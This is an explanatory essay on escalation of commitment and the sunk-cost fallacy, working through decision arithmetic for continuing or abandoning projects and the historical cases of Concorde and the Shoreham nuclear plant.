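Reports can also become more optimistic as they pass up through management, without anyone deciding to conceal a failure. Staw and Ross, whom Dunegan and colleagues quote, wrote that "no one wants to be the conveyor of bad news". If engineers put the chance of success at 50% and each of three layers of management adds five percentage points, the chief executive hears 65%. A chief executive who correctly applies the forward-looking rule to that figure may continue a project that the engineers would have stopped.

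### Funding in small steps

In many projects, nobody considers stopping, whereas these explanations mostly assume that somebody does and decides against it. Suppose that a company's board must approve any spending above $20m, and that a struggling software project needs another $180m over three years. The board might well refuse a single request for $180m, but a department could approve twelve quarterly requests for $15m itself. Each would pay for something sensible, such as fixing a fault or extending a supplier's contract, and would look small beside the value of a working system.

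Renewing a project's funding is also much easier than proposing to stop the project. Renewal is routine, and each official who signs one is responsible for only a quarter's funding, so if the project later fails, each can truthfully say that they approved only a small part of it. To close the project, someone has to raise the question, gather the evidence and argue with colleagues whose jobs depend on the answer.

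The reasons for a project can also change between renewals. *Rethinking Project Escalation* (Berente, Salge and colleagues, 2022) analysed 15 published cases of large information-system projects in trouble and found that decision-makers justified them differently at different stages. A hypothetical payroll system might begin as a way to save money, continue because the old system is out of date, and survive because a new law requires better records. Each reason could be good. But once the department is defending the system on other grounds, evidence that it will never save money has little effect, and nobody compares the system with the alternatives again.

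Some sponsors deliberately exploit the reluctance to stop a project once it has started. According to *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), the film director Elia Kazan got projects started and then relied on the studio head to put in more money instead of halting them. The article presents the studio head as a victim of bias, but a half-made film or a half-built plant may be worth finishing.

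## When is it rational to carry on after bad news?

In 1987 the management researcher Michael Bowen argued that most escalation researchers had assumed what they set out to show. They told people that a project was doing badly, watched them put more money into it and concluded that this was an error. But a project can do badly for a while and still be worth finishing. In *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues set out the argument that results show a project has failed only if the manager already had a credible standard to compare them with. In Bowen's view, a manager without such a standard faces a dilemma and may reinvest without making an error.

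In *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, Bowen (1987) studied 208 students. Those who saw the results of their investment as clearly bad stopped investing, while those who found the results ambiguous put in more. Having a standard to judge by also reduced reinvestment when results fell below it. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) asked people to allocate money to marketing a software product. Some first received clear results and others ambiguous ones, and then everyone received bad results. Only the people who had started with ambiguous results escalated.

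People respond to how clear the bad news is, as a rational investor would. But those who continued after ambiguous results weren't necessarily right to do so, because ambiguity also leaves room for wishful thinking. To judge their decision, we need to know how likely the project was to succeed and how much more it would cost to finish.

### How much should bad news count?

Take the hypothetical plant again. It will be worth $400m if it works, and the company could sell the unfinished site for $50m. Under the forward-looking rule, the chance of success that justifies finishing depends heavily on the remaining cost:

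| Still to spend | Chance of success needed to justify finishing |
|---|---|
| $300m | 87.5% |
| $250m | 75% |
| $100m | 37.5% |
| $20m | 17.5% |

News that cuts the chance of success from 80% to 57% should therefore end the project if $250m is left to pay, but not if $100m is left.

How much bad news should lower the estimated chance of success depends on how confident the company had reason to be beforehand. Suppose it put the chance at 80%, and a trial run then fails. Trial runs fail at 25% of plants that eventually work and at 75% of plants that never do. Of 100 such plants, 80 will eventually work, and 20 of those will fail the trial. Of the 20 that will never work, 15 will fail it. So 35 plants fail the trial, and 20 of them, or 57%, will eventually work. If a working plant is worth $400m and finishing it costs another $100m, the expected gain from finishing is 20/35 × $400m − $100m,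 or about $129m, so the company should continue.

This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to apply repeatedly in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if the plant will work ÷ chance of it if the plant won't).

The old odds were 80 to 20, or 4. Multiplying by 25/75 gives 4/3, which is the same 57%. After a second failed trial the odds fall to 4/9, or 31%. Finishing is then worth $23m, so the company should take the $50m. A manager who had initially put the chance at 50% would have lowered it to 25% after the first failure, and should have stopped then. Two managers who reason correctly can therefore make opposite decisions after the same failed trial if they started with different estimates.

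The calculation assumes that the second failure is new evidence. If the same faulty sensor caused both failures, the second adds little evidence about the plant. It also assumes the company settled how often good plants fail the trial before it saw the result. A manager who decides afterwards that half of good plants fail could do the arithmetic correctly each time and still put the chance that the plant is good at 73% after one failure and 64% after two, and would not stop until the fifth.

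### Paying to find out more

A company can also be right to continue for a while when finishing looks like a bad bet. Suppose that $250m is left to pay and the chance of success is 60%. Finishing is worth −$10m and stopping is worth $50m. But for $15m the company can run a test that will show for certain whether the plant will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and the company would then finish and gain $150m. Otherwise it would sell the site for $50m. Testing first is worth

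0.6 × $150m + 0.4 × $50m − $15m = $95m,

which beats both alternatives. The company could pay up to $60m for the test before stopping became the better choice. This is an example of option value, which is what a company gains by keeping a choice open until it knows more.

All of that value comes from being able to stop. If the managers would finish the plant whatever the test showed, the company would pay $15m for nothing, and continuing would be worth −$25m. Real tests are also rarely conclusive, and managers can follow one inconclusive test with another. Radzicki and colleagues describe a theory in which people reinvest to learn why a project is failing, and eventually learn that they should stop. Whether "we need to learn more" is a good reason to spend money depends on whether anyone has said which result would end the project.

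### The price of stopping

In *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, Bowen and Radzicki (1991) argue that researchers too often judge a project only by comparing the costs and benefits of completing it, and leave out those of stopping. They add that when the cases for completing and stopping are equally strong, the project goes on, because a manager who can't decide leaves it running.

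Suppose the company with the $250m plant would have to pay customers $90m in compensation if the plant never opened. Stopping would then be worth −$40m, so finishing, at −$10m, would be the better choice. This reasoning applies only to costs that finishing avoids, which excludes costs it only postpones, such as a legal duty to clean up the site.

Bowen and Radzicki's own case is EXPO 86, the 1986 world's fair in Vancouver, which Ross and Staw had described as a prototype of escalation. Ross and Staw pointed out that the fair's expected cost had grown from $78m to $1.5bn, and its expected deficit from almost nothing to $311m. Much of that growth came from the organisers' decision to hold a larger fair, and exhibitors were going to pay $698m of the $1.5bn. The provincial premier, William Bennett, also expected the fair to bring tourism, trade and better infrastructure, and to lift the province's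 morale during a recession.

Consultants estimated in 1983 that the larger fair would bring the province $172m in extra taxes and the federal government another $400m. For the province, the other benefits had to be worth at least $139m to cover the rest of the deficit. Bennett later said that about three million people had regained their confidence, and $139m comes to about $46 for each of them. A premier could have defended that sum to voters, but Bennett told Bowen and Radzicki that he had never tried to estimate the benefits and that "you can't put a price on that".

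The weakness in Bowen's position is that if a manager can give intangible benefits any value after the event, no result could show that the project should stop. But these benefits are real, and leaving them out would make many sensible public projects look like errors.

The cost of stopping EXPO also rose over time. In April 1984 the fair's chairman, Jim Pattison, recommended cancelling it unless the building unions settled quickly. He put the write-off at about $80m plus some lawsuits, compared with about $950m if the organisers struggled on to the end of 1985. By the summer of 1985 a newspaper headline described the fair as just as costly to kill as to save. Even if the province was right to finish by then, it could have stopped much more cheaply the year before.

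### Reputation, limited funds and memory

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that people can often rationally let past spending affect their decisions, because it carries information, because they care about their reputation, or because their money and time are limited.

Carrying on can be rational if stopping would make an organisation look unreliable. In the $250m example, stopping is $60m better than finishing if there is no compensation to pay. But suppose that suppliers who had built special equipment for the abandoned plant would charge the company 2% more on its next $4bn of orders. That would cost $80m, so the company should finish. Reputation can also favour stopping, since lenders may prefer a company that drops bad projects. An effect on the manager's reputation alone does not justify either choice.

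When funds are limited, past spending can affect a decision without any bias. Suppose a company with $100m has spent $70m on one design, which needs another $30m and will then be worth $60m. A better design would cost $60m and be worth $130m, but the company has only $30m left and can't borrow, so it should finish the first. If it had spent less, it could have switched. In a study of such companies, those that had spent more would be more likely to persist. A rich company or a government can't use this defence. Nor does it explain the results for takeovers, where Guenzel found that past cost had a larger effect on buyers with easy access to money.

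Past spending can also carry information. In *Mnemonomics* (2011), Baliga and Ely propose that people rely on it because they forget. Someone who remembers spending a lot to start a project, but not why, can infer that it must have looked very promising. In their experiment, participants with full memory tended to be less willing to continue the more they had spent. When the experimenters limited what participants could remember, those who had spent more tended to be more willing to continue. Something similar could happen in a large organisation, where the people who started a project may have left. But the inference is only about how the project looked at the start, so it shouldn't outweigh later evidence, and anyone who still has the original forecasts doesn't need it.

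### Can past investment itself be a reason?

So far, past spending has mattered only because of its connection with something in the future, but some philosophers think it can be a more direct reason to continue. Doody's *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* defines honouring sunk costs as choosing to carry on when you would have stopped had you not sunk those costs, with everything else held fixed.

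Robert Nozick, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), defended honouring sunk costs as a way to resist temptation. An article from the Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre, explains the idea. Suppose you know on Friday that you should go to a concert on Saturday but will feel like staying at home. If you tend to honour sunk costs, you can buy the ticket on Friday to make yourself go. Showing the ticket to a doubtful friend may also convince them that you will be there.

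Nozick's argument assumes that your judgement on Friday is better than your judgement on Saturday, and that the tendency does more good than harm overall. The main objection, which Doody credits to David Steele, is that a tendency may be useful to have even when it isn't reasonable to act on it. If you would be better off at home on Saturday, the ticket is still not a reason to go. The argument is weaker still after bad news, because the person who has heard the news knows more than the person who made the commitment. Nozick's reasoning suits a manager tempted to drop a sound project because it has become tedious, but not one who has just learned that the product won't sell.

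Thomas Kelly argues in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) that present choices can change the significance of past actions, though not the events themselves. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes one of Kelly's examples, in which other people have made great sacrifices for something valuable and you might prefer that they had not made them in vain. If that preference is reasonable and finishing what they began would satisfy it, their sacrifices give you a reason to finish.

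This can fit into the forward-looking rule. Let R be the value of redeeming past sacrifices, which the company gets only if the project succeeds. It should continue if

p(V + R) − C > S.

With $250m left to pay and a 60% chance of success, finishing the plant makes sense only if R is more than $100m. But R may grow as people sacrifice more. If the managers value redemption at 25 cents for every dollar already spent, they should stop the plant after spending $200m, when R is $50m, but finish it after spending $800m, when R is $200m, even though the remaining cost and prospects are the same in both cases. The formula then treats the sunk-cost effect as a preference, and the case for spending more on a failing project gets stronger each year.

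In *Sunk Costs*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Brian (2004) objects that Kelly doesn't say which past actions are worth redeeming. Lives lost in a just cause seem more worth redeeming than shareholders' money. Even then, continuing puts more lives at risk, and anyone who dies will also have died in vain if the cause fails.

Doody's own argument is that carrying on can serve a reasonable wish to look like someone whose plans succeed. People rarely know how anyone reached a decision, so they judge one another by results. If you have paid $100 for an opera ticket, you feel some pressure to go even if you no longer want to. You would feel no such pressure if a clerk had mistakenly given you the ticket in place of a $100 note, though you would have lost the same amount. Nor would you feel any pressure to wear a hired raincoat on a sunny day. Doody argues that going to the opera hides the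 fact that your plans did not work out, whereas wearing the raincoat would advertise it.

If this is right, the pressure should disappear when everyone can see that the project was a mistake. Doody cites several experiments in which the sunk-cost effect was much smaller when people could see that investing more would leave them worse off than if they had never started, but calls the evidence scant.

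One objection is that you are then going to protect your image, not to honour sunk costs. If unused opera tickets exploded, it would be sensible to go, but nobody would say you were honouring sunk costs. Doody replies that the connection is much closer here, because buying the ticket is what makes staying at home look like a failure. This seems a fair defence of the opera-goer. But Doody accepts that honouring sunk costs is irrational for someone whose main aim is to make money, which is officially the aim of most companies. In a company or a government, the people from whom a manager hides a mistake are also often the ones paying for it.

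Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, in *Choices without preferences* (2025), start from the fact that people often can't rank their options. Suppose a company can't say which of two designs is better, even if one costs $5m more. It switches from the first to the second, and later pays $5m to switch back. Each switch seemed acceptable, but the company now has the design it started with and is $5m poorer. Sticking with the first design would have avoided the loss. This argument for carrying on no longer applies once bad news has made the chosen design clearly worse.

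IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025), an article about this work, cites Apple's Lisa as an example of worthwhile persistence. The $10,000 computer failed after its launch in 1983, but Apple used its graphical interface in the Macintosh the next year. This reuse is better evidence for the Lisa's salvage value than for persistence, since the interface succeeded in a different product.

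### What an outsider would need to know

The fact that a project continued after bad news is only weak evidence that its manager would have continued regardless. Suppose that half of managers would continue whatever happened, and that the other half would continue only when it was right to, which after one failed trial is 60% of the time. Of 100 projects that have failed one trial, 50 continue under the stubborn managers and 30 under the careful ones. Learning that a project continued therefore raises the chance that its manager is stubborn only from 50% to 62.5%. If the stubborn managers' projects are no different from the others, those managers are also right, by luck, to continue 30 of their 50, so 60 of the 80 projects that continue should do so.

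Continuing after repeated bad news is stronger evidence of stubbornness than continuing after a single setback. If it is right to continue only 5% of the time after four failed trials, then about 95% of the managers who are still going are stubborn. This figure describes the managers as a group, though, and any one of them may know something the observer doesn't.

In principle Doody's definition supplies the test: would the manager have stopped if nobody had spent anything, with everything else the same? Guenzel could approximate this by comparing many takeovers, but for a single project nobody can observe the alternative. An outsider has to look for other facts:

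| Possible reason for continuing | What an outsider would need to know |
|---|---|
| Little left to pay | An independent estimate of the remaining cost, and how accurate earlier estimates were |
| Strong expectations and weak bad news | The estimated chance of success before the news, and which results managers had said would change their minds |
| Learning more | What the next test could show, and whether the managers would stop if it went badly |
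| Cost of closing | The cancellation terms, and whether finishing avoids these costs or postpones them |
| Reputation | Who would trust the organisation less, and what that would cost it |
| Money already spent | Whether people with the same evidence and no past involvement would also continue |

Most of these facts are private, and managers may never have written some of them down. Estimates they produce after the bad news are much less useful, because a manager who wants to continue can adjust them until they justify continuing.

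The eventual result doesn't show whether carrying on was rational either. The company that saw one failed trial and had $100m left to pay was right to finish its plant, even though there was a 43% chance that the plant would be worthless.

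## Was Concorde kept going because of money already spent?

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976. It cost about ten times the original estimate, before allowing for inflation, and only the two countries' national airlines bought it. The sunk-cost fallacy is also called the "Concorde fallacy" after it. Britain has since opened its Cabinet papers, so historians can check whether the money already spent was what kept the project going.

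The term "Concorde fallacy" comes from biology. In 1976 Richard Dawkins and T. R. Carlisle argued in *Nature* that other biologists had misunderstood why animals desert their young. They reasoned that even after weeks on a nest, a bird should stay only if the chicks are worth the effort still to come. Coleman and Gross (1991) credit the phrase "commit the Concorde fallacy" to later papers by Weatherhead and by Dawkins and Brockmann. Coleman and Gross found no explicit definition, so they proposed "decisions based on past investment patterns rather than expected future benefits". The biologists used the aircraft only as a familiar comparison.

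Owen (2002), in *Concorde*, reprints many of the British papers alongside the recollections of people who took part. They give these figures, in the prices of each date:

| Date | Estimated development cost, both countries | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | £75–95m | 150–500 |
| November 1962 | £150–170m | Fewer than 170 |
| June 1966 | About £500m | 150 |
| July 1967 | £550–600m | 74 provisional reservations |
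| March 1974 | £1,070m | 9 orders; the makers forecast demand for 130 of an improved version |

### A treaty with no way out

Past spending can't explain why the project began, because Britain had until then paid only for research and design studies. R. A. Butler, the deputy prime minister, told the Cabinet in November 1962 that most of his committee thought the case for the project could not rest on a normal economic return. Peter Baldwin, then a Cabinet official, recalled that the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, settled the matter by saying that he would not let the French president, de Gaulle, do it alone. *A treaty too far* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002) concludes from the archives that political and technological motives outweighed economics in both countries. *The Road to Concorde* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002) adds that Britain was in a weak position by 1961 because the United States did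 not want to be its partner.

The British and French governments signed a treaty to share Concorde's work, cost and proceeds equally. It set no limit on the cost and had no clause allowing either side to withdraw. Touscoz (1965), in *La coopération aéronautique franco-britannique*, noted that lawyers seemed to have ignored the treaty, although it had been called the most important in the history of aviation.

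Accounts differ on why the clause was missing. Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who did most of the negotiating, told an official that nobody could start something so large with the French by assuming they would stop. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, heard from colleagues that the omission was deliberate, because the French usually backed out. FlightGlobal, an aviation news publisher, likewise reports that Macmillan insisted on the omission because he doubted that France would keep going. Aubrey Jones, who as minister of supply had proposed a joint project to the French in 1959, said one of his motives was that he was tired of the Treasury cancelling aircraft and thought it would find a project with another country harder to cancel.

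Britain was therefore locked in almost from the day it signed, when it had spent very little.

### The attempt to leave in 1964

In June 1964 an adviser told the prime minister, Alec Douglas-Home, that Concorde's estimated cost had reached at least £275m and that the rational course would probably be to drop the aircraft (National Archives, 1964). The adviser dismissed past spending as a reason to continue, because the two countries would have spent no more than £30–50m by the end of the year and Britain could write off its half. But the adviser thought dropping Concorde "would not be practical politics", because the French were determined to continue and the aircraft was a symbol of modernisation.

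Harold Wilson's Labour government took office that October and tried to drop Concorde. Its ministers had not chosen the project, so they had no decision of their own to justify. But they announced their doubts without consulting the French, who then hinted that they might sue in the International Court at The Hague. The government's lawyers advised that Britain would lose and might have to pay about £200m. Denza, who researched the figure, explained that Britain would have to compensate France for its losses, so the French would get the credit while Britain paid half the bill. In January 1965 the government announced that it would honour the treaty.

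The damages threatened if Britain withdrew from Concorde were several times what Britain and France had spent on it. A few months later, the same government cancelled the TSR-2, a British military aircraft. Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister, described it as a much bigger and more advanced project than the others he was cancelling. If past spending had held ministers back from cancelling Concorde, the TSR-2 should have been harder to give up.

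The lawyers may have been too pessimistic. M. J. Michell, an official who joined the Concorde division in 1969, later believed that the French ministry's own lawyers had expected to lose. Jenkins heard high-level hints, which he could not fully verify, that France would have given way if Britain had held out a little longer. But Handel Davies, who was talking to French officials at the time, had no doubt that they meant to sue.

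### Paying to stay or paying to leave

In June 1966 the Cabinet Secretary, Burke Trend, gave Wilson figures that allow a rough test of whether staying in the project made sense. Britain had spent £40m of a development share that might reach £250m, leaving £210m to spend. A levy on sales might return £30–35m, so staying would cost a further net sum of about £175–180m. If Britain left and lost in court, it might have to pay the French for the extra cost of finishing alone, roughly £210m.

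On those figures, leaving was cheaper on average only if the chance of having to pay was below about 85%. The calculation leaves out jobs, technology and relations with France, all of which Trend counted as reasons to stay. If the lawyers were right, most of the £210m was a sunk cost, like the bills under a take-or-pay contract, so ministers could reasonably ignore it and ask what else they would gain by staying.

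A year later Trend wrote that the aircraft's weight, noise, cost and sonic booms got worse every time anyone looked at them. He now doubted that the French would sue. He also did not think that leaving the project would do much harm to Britain's application to join the European Economic Community, since "carrying on certainly has not made it any better!"

In January 1968 the Cabinet again considered withdrawing. Leaving at once could cost £200m in damages and £50m in cancellation charges to British firms, which would probably wipe out the savings. The Attorney General advised that if Britain waited until 1969, and it was clear by then that the aircraft would not sell, a court would probably accept that Britain could leave. Waiting would cost another £100m, plus the same £50m in charges. If Britain was going to leave anyway, waiting was worth the extra £100m as long as the chance of avoiding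 the £200m in damages was better than even.

Some ministers warned that, under this plan, somebody would always argue in 1969 that more time and money would solve the technical difficulties. The Cabinet therefore asked Tony Benn, the minister of technology, to work out conditions in advance, preferably a minimum number of firm orders. According to Kossoff (1999), in *Tony Benn tried to kill Concorde*, Benn sought a tacit understanding with his French counterpart that either government could end the project if development cost more than £600m. In return, Britain would commit itself fully until the end of 1969. Kossoff took this to be a secret strategy for withdrawing, but Benn, in *The real story is that I fought to see Concorde fly*, called that a serious misunderstanding of the papers.

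The prototype first flew in March 1969, two weeks before the Attorney General again set out the chances of cancelling. Britain stayed in the project, and FlightGlobal's *How Concorde's flight impeded UK axe* describes the flight as an influential consideration, presumably because it was harder to argue that the project had failed once the aircraft had flown.

### The market disappears

Under Edward Heath, whose Conservative government took office in 1970, the main obstacle to cancelling Concorde was Europe. The Press' *Reservations on Concorde* (1971) carried a report that ministers had put off a decision until the EEC talks resumed, to keep a bargaining counter. Heath's policy staff later advised that Britain could not cancel without endangering its EEC membership, because the French president, Georges Pompidou, was personally committed to the aircraft. BBC News' *Concorde 'hopeless'* (2005)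 reports that British officials doubted they could sell more than 10, while the French hoped to make 125–175. Sir George Edwards, who ran the British manufacturer, had called airlines' reservations "phoney orders", and in January 1973 Pan American and TWA gave theirs up.

By early 1974 a joint committee of British and French officials had concluded that the market had virtually disappeared. That was the kind of change that Britain had been hoping would let it leave legally. Labour returned to power in March, and Benn, now industry secretary, published the figures, which are in Hansard (1974), the official record of Parliament. The two countries would recover none of the £1,070m development cost, and Britain still had £130m of its share to spend. Benn also gave the cost to Britain of each option over the next four years:

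| Option | Cost to public funds, 1974–78 |
|---|---|
| Stop production now | £80m |
| Finish the 16 aircraft in hand | £205–245m |
| Adopt the manufacturers' plan for an improved version | £385–515m |

Finishing the 16 aircraft would cost £125–165m more than stopping, and British Airways expected to lose money flying them. Stopping would cost £80m, including redundancy and unemployment pay but apparently not damages paid to France. Any such damages would have reduced the difference. Ken Binning, who ran the project in the ministry, recalled that officials still thought France would probably sue if Britain left without its agreement, but that the French took the published figures more calmly than expected.

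In July, Wilson and the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, agreed to complete the 16 aircraft and no more. According to Binning, they decided in 15 minutes, on grounds of honour. Jobs mattered too, since Concorde supported up to 21,000 of them in Britain, and the extra cost of finishing the aircraft came to about £6,000–8,000 per job over four years. Many of the jobs were in Bristol, where Benn was an MP. The test pilot Brian Trubshaw remembered workers at a mass meeting there handing Benn a note saying that his job depended on them. In France, according to the flight-test engineer Henri Perrier, more than 90% of the public opposed cancelling.

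This is the decision that past spending is most likely to have influenced to some degree. When an MP asked about benefits to other industries, Benn replied that work that had taken "half a generation of skill, effort and craftmanship" deserved respect. A speaker in the House of Lords, also quoted in Hansard, defended the project by citing eleven years of joint work, the 21,000 jobs and the parts already made. Those parts lowered the cost of finishing, but Benn's figures allowed for that, and stopping was still cheaper. The two leaders may have paid the difference to protect jobs and good relations, which can be a reasonable choice. They also turned down the manufacturers' more expensive plan, which is hard to explain by a simple wish to recover the money already spent.

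Concorde entered service in January 1976. In 1979 the British government let British Airways write off the price of its aircraft in exchange for 80% of any future surplus, but no surplus appeared. With the purchase price written off, British Airways and Air France later made an operating profit at premium fares. It made sense to keep flying, even though the money British taxpayers had spent, about £880m, was gone.

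### The airliner that Congress stopped

The United States abandoned its own supersonic airliner after spending far more than Britain had when it first tried to leave the Concorde project. President Kennedy committed the government to the American project in 1963, and by 1971 it had spent nearly a billion dollars, according to *The Supersonic Transport* (2019). Britain's £40m in 1966 was worth about $110m. President Nixon defended the American project on much the same grounds as European ministers, appealing to national greatness and technological leadership in *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*.

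But Nixon needed new money from Congress each year. In 1970 the Senate voted 52–41 to end the funding, and in December it blocked a compromise bill that would have kept it, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act* (2023). In March 1971 the House of Representatives, which had supported the project the year before, voted 218–204 against further funding, as *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reported. The Senate agreed a few days later by 51–46. In May it refused by 58–37 to revive the project, then voted 92–3 to pay termination costs to the manufacturers and the airlines that had invested, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971).

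Nixon also wanted to continue, so the difference was partly in who had the power to stop. The American project needed a majority vote in Congress to continue, and members voted in public on a project they did not run. British ministers had to break a treaty to stop Concorde, and they discussed that in private. Parliament asked more than a thousand questions about Concorde, but Owen found that its committees had little apparent effect. Bringing in new people was not enough by itself, because the Labour ministers who took office in 1964 wanted to cancel but, unlike Congress, had a partner who could sue them.

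The comparison has limits. The Americans had more left to pay because they had not finished a prototype, whereas Concorde had been flying for two years. The vote in March 1971 was also close, and the Senate would have restored the money if three senators had changed sides.

### How much did past spending matter?

Money already spent seems to have mattered very little in the 1960s. Philip Jones, who worked on Concorde in the ministry from 1967, recalled that ministers reviewed the project every three to six months and "would have got out of it if they could". They also knew the economics were poor. Nick Gardner, who was responsible for the cost estimates, said that no economic appraisal ever gave any chance of recovering the development cost. Britain stayed in mainly because of the expected cost of breaking the treaty and because it wanted to join the EEC.

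The companies were more prone to wishful thinking. In a 1967 paper, Peter Champion of the British Aircraft Corporation predicted the aircraft's final weight to within about 1% and forecast much higher costs than his colleagues expected. The managing director told him to tear the paper up, but later accepted it.

By 1974 the legal case for staying was weaker and stopping was cheaper, so the sunk-cost effect is a more plausible part of the explanation. But jobs, honour and relations with France could explain the decision on their own, and the British papers do not show ministers continuing in order to avoid waste. The French government's reasoning is harder to judge because most of this evidence is British.

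Michell thought annual spending was never high enough to force a decision, and that there was always a feeling that all would be well "if we could only just get over the next hump". He also remembered that the public seemed to grow fonder of Concorde as its costs rose. If the sunk-cost effect was at work, it may have been stronger among voters than among the ministers who were trying to withdraw from the project.

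## How was the Shoreham nuclear plant finished and then abandoned?

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), a private electric utility, spent about 20 years and $5.6bn on a nuclear power station at Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island, New York. It finished the plant but never ran it commercially, and in 1989 it agreed to give the plant up in return for a financial rescue paid for by its customers. LILCO had got into a position similar to that of Britain, which stayed in the Concorde project largely because leaving might have cost more than staying.

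### From $75m to $5.6bn

LILCO announced plans for the plant in April 1965, when demand for electricity on Long Island was growing by more than 10% a year and the federal government was urging utilities to build reactors. Ross and Staw date the announcement to 1966. Most of the figures below come from the New York State Comptroller's history of the plant, *Long Island Power Authority Staff Study* (1996).

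| Date | Stage | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | LILCO announces a nuclear plant | $65–75m |
| 1967 | LILCO chooses a 540-megawatt reactor, due in 1973 | $124m |
| 1969 | LILCO enlarges it to 820 megawatts, due in 1975 | $217m |
| 1973 | LILCO gets its construction permit; plant due in 1977 | $560m |
| Late 1970s | Construction continues, with federal design changes | Nearly $2bn |
| 1983–85 | LILCO finishes the plant and tests it at low power | $5.6bn (final cost) |

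The larger reactor accounts for little of the cost increase. The 1967 plan came to about $230 per kilowatt of capacity, and the finished plant cost about $6,800 per kilowatt.

LILCO waited eight years for its construction permit, partly because it had changed the design and partly because local groups opposed the plant. During construction it repeatedly had to alter the plant to meet new federal safety rules, and it blamed these changes for most of the extra cost and delay. The delay was expensive because LILCO was building with borrowed money. Interest and other financing costs made up $2bn of the final $5.6bn. But the state's Public Service Commission, which sets electricity prices, decided in December 1985 that management's mistakes had caused $1.4bn of the total.

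In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated, and about 15,000 people demonstrated at Shoreham that June. The accident led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal body that licenses reactors, to require operators to work out evacuation plans with state and local governments. A county could not license or ban a reactor, but it could now refuse to help with the plan.

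In February 1983, the legislature of Suffolk County, where Shoreham stands, voted 15–1 that nobody could safely evacuate the county after a serious accident. The only way off Long Island by road is through New York City, at least 60 miles from some of the people who would have had to leave. The state's new governor, Mario Cuomo, then ordered officials not to approve any evacuation plan that LILCO sponsored. LILCO completed major construction the same year.

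The company wrote its own plan and held an exercise in February 1986. That June, neighbouring Nassau County barred it from sheltering evacuees in the county's Coliseum sports arena or any other county building, according to Suffolk County's *Motion for Reconsideration of CLI-86-11*, which asked the NRC not to go ahead with hearings on the exercise. Federal officials still approved the plan without local participation.

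### The low-power test

By 1985 LILCO had finished the plant but might never be allowed to use it. The NRC let the company test the reactor at up to 5% of full power, which it did that August. Even a low-power test makes the fuel and parts of the plant radioactive, so if LILCO abandoned the plant after the test, somebody would have to decontaminate it and dispose of the fuel. That work eventually cost about $297m.

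LILCO officials later told the auditors that management had thought a full licence probable and that more delay would only add to the cost. The second reason needs some care. LILCO owed the interest on its existing debt whether or not it ran the test, so waiting hurt the company only by postponing the plant's income. Suppose that testing at once would have opened the plant six months sooner, and that this was worth $200m to LILCO. If q is the chance that the plant would ever run, the test was worthwhile only if

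$200m × q > $297m × (1 − q),

which means that q had to be above about 60%. The county and the governor had by then been refusing to cooperate for two years, so 60% looks optimistic. Management was right about the licence, which came in 1989, but the plant still never ran. It had apparently estimated the chance of a licence when it needed the chance of opening.

### Why the company could not simply stop

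The 1986 state law that prepared the way for closing Shoreham also created the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA). According to the law, the strain of the investment had forced LILCO to suspend its dividends, "severely threatening the continued economic viability of LILCO" (LIPA (2016)).

The $5.6bn was a sunk cost for society as a whole, but most of it was not sunk for LILCO, which might still recover the money from its customers. The Public Service Commission disallowed $1.4bn, leaving $4.2bn that LILCO could hope to collect through electricity prices. If it could do so only by opening the plant, a 20% chance of opening would have been worth $840m to the company, while closing the plant would have brought in nothing and probably bankrupted it. Managers with no attachment to past decisions would then have kept trying for the sake of that future income, unless another year of trying cost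 more than $840m.

This reasoning fits the mid-1980s much better than the 1970s, when LILCO had yet to spend most of the money and repeatedly underestimated how much more it would need. After its estimate reached nearly $2bn, the plant cost at least another $3.6bn. Anyone who had known that in the late 1970s would have had a strong case for stopping.

### Ross and Staw's stages

Ross and Staw used Shoreham to examine a model in which the main causes of escalation change as a project ages. An organisation starts a project because it expects the project to pay off. When the results disappoint, psychological causes such as self-justification help keep it going. Social and organisational causes become stronger later, as the organisation commits more resources and the loss from cancelling grows. According to Winch's *Escalation in major projects* (2013), Ross and Staw had first found this order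 at EXPO 86.

The beginning and end of the Shoreham project are easy to match to the model. In the 1960s LILCO had ordinary business reasons to build, including growing demand and the savings it expected from a larger reactor. By the 1980s the company's survival depended on the plant. The 1970s are harder to match, because rising cost estimates alone can't show whether managers were justifying themselves or just forecasting badly.

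Ross and Staw concluded that the case supported a model of this kind. But *Escalation of Commitment Behaviour* (Rice, 2010), a critical history of the field, reports that Shoreham did not entirely fit, and that the study raised doubts about whether any model could predict the order of the causes. By 1997 Staw was calling the stages a "useful conceptual tool rather than an accurate representation of reality". He replaced them with a model that has no fixed order, in which psychological, social and organisational forces distort how people see a project's economics and also influence the decision directly. The project continues as long as these forces are at least as strong as the bad news.

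Shoreham also led Ross and Staw to add a group of causes they called contextual, which come from outside the organisation, such as government support and pressure from local businesses that would benefit. At Shoreham these forces conflicted, since federal policy favoured nuclear power while the county and eventually the state opposed the plant.

Rice reports that Ross and Staw also observed that an organisation running several projects can sustain a failing one indefinitely by offsetting its losses with profits from the others. LILCO could not do this for long because Shoreham was too large for the rest of the business to support.

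One case can't show how much any of these causes matters. Shoreham attracted researchers because it ended so badly. Managers of a plant that had similar overruns but opened and recovered its costs might have reasoned the same way, and nobody would have studied them as an example of escalation. To learn whether self-justification makes failure more likely, a researcher would need to compare both kinds of plant.

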